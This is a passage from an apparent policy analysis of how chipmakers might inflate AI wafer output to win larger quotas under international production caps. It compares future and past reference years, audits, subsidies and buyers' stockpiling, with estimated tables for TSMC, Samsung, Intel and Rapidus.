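Government subsidies could make inflation profitable when it otherwise wouldn't be. In the example above, Samsung would accept a $10,000 loss on a wafer only if the chance of a cap were at least one in five. If a subsidy covered half the loss, a one-in-ten chance would be enough. A government might offer such a subsidy because national quotas would limit its whole industry for years, and it may also care about military supply or jobs. In China, the state often owns the chipmaker too. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so a large part of the industry there may be able to bear losses that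 private shareholders would refuse.

However, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus together make only a tenth of the AI wafers in this example, so even doubling their output would add just 10% to the total. They could take a noticeable amount of quota from TSMC without adding many chips to the world's supply. Only TSMC could inflate the total by much more, and it has little reason to under a fixed cap.

### Two years of talks with a future reference year

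Suppose governments announce talks in January and say that AI wafers started in the following calendar year will set the baselines. In the first few months, companies would probably take the cheapest steps, such as announcing plants, placing tool orders they could later cancel, and lobbying for a definition of AI chips that covered their other products. Those that expected to need packaging lines would also order the equipment at once, because it might not be working until well into the second year.

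By the middle of the first year, weaker producers could finish cheap AI designs for their idle lines. They would have no reason to run many of these wafers before January, when wafers would start to count, and might even do maintenance early and hold back some wafer starts until the new year. During the second year they would run as many wafers as they could and postpone repairs. In December they would fill their lines with wafers that would not be finished until the following spring.

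The next table estimates the result. It assumes that AI wafer output would have doubled in two years without any talks, with the smaller companies growing slightly faster. In this estimate, Samsung and Intel each inflate their output by 40%, between the 28% and 56% by which Spanish and Greek cement plants exceeded their predicted output. Rapidus doubles its output. TSMC adds 1% by switching a few lines if it expects a fixed cap, and 10% if it expects a cap set as a percentage of baseline.

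| AI wafers started | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | Rapidus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the talks | 900 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reference year, nobody inflates | 1,760 | 150 | 80 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Reference year, fixed cap expected | 1,778 | 210 | 112 | 20 | 2,120 |
| Reference year, percentage cap expected | 1,936 | 210 | 112 | 20 | 2,278 |

Baseline gaming adds 6% to reference-year output under the fixed cap and 14% under the percentage cap. If every company inflated by half as much or twice as much, the ranges would be 3% to 12% and 7% to 28%, respectively. These figures depend on the assumptions, the least certain of which is TSMC's 10%. If TSMC didn't inflate at all, gaming would add only 5% under the percentage cap.

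The number of working chips would rise by less, because the smaller companies would probably have lower yields. At the yields in the earlier example, 40% for a newcomer and 75% for an established company, their 102 extra wafers would give as many working dies as 54 of TSMC's. Working dies under the fixed cap would then increase by about 3.8% instead of 6%.

An outsider would struggle to detect a 6% rise in an industry that had just doubled. Stocks of unpackaged dies would be a better sign, especially at a company with few AI customers. So would a sharp drop in wafer starts the following January, though chipmakers would know this and might reduce them gradually.

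### The same two years with a past reference year

Now suppose governments announce in January that the previous year's wafer starts will set the baselines, and that auditors will check them. The next table compares the resulting quotas with those above. The fixed cap is 1,600 wafers, or 80% of what the industry would otherwise have made in the second year. Figures are rounded.

| Rule | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | Rapidus | Total |
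|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, future year, nobody inflates | 1,408 | 120 | 64 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Fixed cap, future year, with inflation | 1,342 | 158 | 85 | 15 | 1,600 |
| 80% of baseline, future year, with inflation | 1,549 | 168 | 90 | 16 | 1,822 |
| Fixed cap, past year with audits | 1,440 | 112 | 48 | 0 | 1,600 |

If quotas are based on a past year instead of an inflated future one, TSMC receives 98 more wafers of quota, Intel loses almost half of its quota and Rapidus loses all of it. The first year of talks would therefore be mainly a political fight. The smaller companies would say, with some justice, that the earlier date punishes them for growing. Their governments would ask for exceptions for plants under construction, and the United States could point to the terms it has already offered Taiwan.

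TSMC's support for using an earlier year as the baseline would depend on whether that year also set the size of the cap. If every chipmaker were allowed 80% of its output from that year, the total would be only 800 wafers, less than half of what the industry would otherwise make two years later. TSMC would want to use the earlier year to calculate each company's share and a recent year to set the total.

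Some companies would dispute the records. Iraq's highest claim was 22% above its audited figure. If Samsung and Intel exaggerated by as much and the auditors accepted every claimed wafer, TSMC's quota would fall from 1,440 to about 1,409. TSMC would lose more if quotas were based on a future year's output and companies raised production to get larger ones. Exaggerated claims also wouldn't add to the number of wafers made.

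Running extra wafers just to raise recorded output would usually stop being worthwhile. Suppose companies see a 50% chance of a cap and, if it comes, a 30% chance that negotiators will replace the old date with a later one. Samsung should then accept a loss of up to about $7,500 on an extra wafer, but the wafer would cost it $10,000. With an announced future year and the same chance of a cap, it should accept up to about $25,000. If companies came to see a 50% chance that the old date would be replaced, the limit would rise from $7,500 to about $12,500, and some of them would start running extra wafers again.

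Buyers would stockpile chips under either design, because the incentive comes from the cap and not the baseline. Cloud companies would want as many chips as possible before the limit began, and Chinese buyers would have a second reason to hurry if they expected tighter export controls. TSMC's lines are full, so much of this demand would raise prices instead of output. But if TSMC moved enough lines from phone chips to raise its AI output by 5%, it would add 88 wafers. That is nearly as many as the three smaller companies add to win quota in the other scenario, and these chips would work, be sold and remain in data centres after the cap began. To limit this stockpiling, governments would have to control sales during the talks or count existing chips against each country's allowance.
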